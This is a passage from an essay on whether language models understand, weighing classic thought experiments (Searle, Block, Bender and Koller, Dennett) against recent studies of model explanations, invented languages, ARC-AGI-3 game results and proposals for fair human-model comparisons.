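These results support West and colleagues' description of models as a "counterpoint" to human intelligence, at least for some models. Eight of the ten models had difficulty with different conditions than people did. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. The comparison included only 11 people, so it is tentative evidence that the difference is not a fixed feature of language models.

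### Whether behaviour could ever show understanding

Even if a model matched people on every such test, some philosophers would deny that it understood anything. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. The answers may correctly imply that a man who stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt didn't eat it, though Searle doesn't know that the story mentions a hamburger. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a computer running these rules would have nothing that he lacks.

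The best reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and any understanding belongs to the whole. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. But he would then answer questions about the hamburger in Chinese while saying in English that he knew nothing about it, so his English reports would be a poor guide to what the memorised system could do. Searle's argument is strongest for the experiential sense of understanding, because it relies on how things seem to the man in the room. It can't show that the room lacks understanding in the ability-based sense, because it assumes that the room passes every test. In the model-based sense, whether the room understands depends on whether the rules keep track of who ate what or just list stock replies.

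In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, as the model-based account requires.

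Nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table of every sensible conversation. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that converses well on new subjects must use something more compact than a table, so good conversation is evidence of inner structure, though not proof. Good scores on published exams are much weaker evidence, because a table of answers to 1,000 known questions fits in a small file.

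The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that even a very clever learner can't get meaning from text alone. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

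A language model's training text contains far more about the world than the two people's messages in the octopus argument. It includes advice on bears from people who have met them, and current models can give sensible answers when asked for such advice. Models can also learn structure that no single passage states, as the random-walk taxi model did when it built a street map from lists of directions. The octopus argument has therefore been a poor guide to what models can do. Its claim that understanding in the model-based sense requires a representation of bears to be connected to real bears is harder to dismiss. Images and the use of software connect some models to things outside text, but people still disagree about how much connection understanding requires.

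Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" seems to describe models that write well but fail questions about their writing. In one example, he compared a termite mound, an elaborate structure whose builders have no plan, with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks similar but did have a plan. Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and consisted of further competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that Gaudí had and the termites lacked. For example, Gaudí could explain his arches and redesign them for another site.

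This ability-based view is the best reply to anyone who uses the phrase to dismiss models altogether. If a model can explain, question and adapt what it produces, it has at least some comprehension in Dennett's sense. His account doesn't settle how many of these competences are enough.

### Explanations and unfamiliar rules

A model's explanation can be fluent but wrong about why something worked. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model make programs run faster and improve neural network training. At each step, the model proposed a change and explained what effect it would have. He then checked whether the change helped and whether the measurements shifted as the explanation implied.

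| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Improving network training | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model predicted that a program would run faster because the processor would find more of its data in fast memory. The program did run up to 1.3% faster, but the processor found data there about as often as before. In another case, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its remedy made the result much worse.

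The first row is good evidence that a model can act successfully without explaining its action correctly. The second is less surprising, since a doctor can diagnose a disease correctly and still choose a treatment that fails. Chacón Sartori didn't give people the same tasks, and he notes that people also invent explanations for their own choices. The study also doesn't test whether more coherent explanations were less accurate, because the required format made all of them coherent.

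Other recent work counts against the idea that models only reuse familiar word patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving examples. The rules combined rare features with ones that no known language has, so familiar patterns often led to wrong answers. For every rule, at least one model clearly moved towards the described behaviour, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

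The researchers describe this as evidence of abstraction but "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding". They wanted to show that models can follow such rules, so uneven results don't undermine the conclusion. But the results don't show how reliably models follow them, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models may sometimes have the relevant knowledge but lack control over which patterns guide their writing.

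### Games with no stored answers

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn new rules by acting. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The unpublished games have no human answers for a model to copy. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the results of OpenAI's latest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

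Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, and 96.7% with that software even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This suggests many of the failures in the standard setup happened because Astra lost earlier work, not because it was unable to learn the rules.

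Both scores are useful, but for different comparisons. The standard setup treats all models alike, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. The setup that preserves reasoning may be fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

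ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This puts Astra well ahead of a typical successful player, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against the best players.

Block's table couldn't produce this result, and trying every possible move would take far more actions. Astra must have worked out rules from a few observations. This is strong evidence of understanding in the ability-based sense, at least of these games. It also counts against the view that models can do well only where people have already supplied the answers. Astra's notes included compact instructions such as "retract10 to2", which ARC Prize interprets as a symbolic model of each game. The notes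 probably helped Astra play in the standard setup, where it depended on them to remember earlier work.

The action count doesn't include what Astra learned in training, just as it doesn't include people's years of playing other games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a short story. The test doesn't require a player to explain the rules or judge someone else's play. ARC Prize itself says the result isn't proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

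Winning also does not show that Astra has aims of its own. Lin distinguishes competence at a task from agency and warns against treating fluent output as evidence of beliefs or desires.

### What a fair comparison needs

To test the teacher's inference, researchers would have to give the same people and models several tasks on the same material. Each person and model could summarize 200 unpublished news articles. For each article, they would then pick the correct summary from a set in which the others are plausible but incorrect, explain what is wrong with one of the incorrect summaries, and revise their own summary after the researchers changed a fact in the article. People should write the incorrect summaries, so that a preference for machine-written style doesn't affect the scores.

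Separate scores for producing, judging, explaining and applying would show where a model falls short of people. Keeping the results for each article would also show whether success at one task predicts success at another. The quantity that matters for the inference is

P(explains correctly | wrote a good summary)

which is the probability that someone who wrote a good summary of an article can also explain the error in a bad one. The researchers should also calculate the probability after a bad summary. If the two probabilities were the same, the quality of the summary would be no evidence about the ability to explain.

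Altering test questions helps to separate understanding from memory. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, greatly changed models' scores. A better alteration changes the right answer, so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. People need to take the altered tests too, because they also make mistakes when a familiar problem changes slightly. Their measured scores would replace the assumption that people would do nearly perfectly, which is common in the studies of keystones, potemkins and the original paradox.

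*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader version of such a comparison. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Generation has its own score because the ability to produce good output can be partly separate from the ability to decide what to produce. Reading comprehension is classed under perception.

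They recommend unpublished tasks in varied formats, with independent checks of both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Each system would get a profile showing the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty. A system could outperform 99% of people in generation and do worse than half of them in social cognition, a difference that a single average would hide.

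The framework assesses the whole system, including its built-in tools, which fits the way people use models but complicates comparison with people. A history test doesn't measure what a system remembers if the system can search the internet during it. Burnell and colleagues therefore want people to have the same tools. They also deliberately measure what a system can do rather than how it does it, so a profile can't show whether a system understands in the model-based sense.

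Scores for each cognitive faculty aren't enough to support the teacher's inference either, because they don't show whether a system can explain the work it has just produced. Existing tests also have large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking, as a writer does when she notices that her draft contradicts itself.
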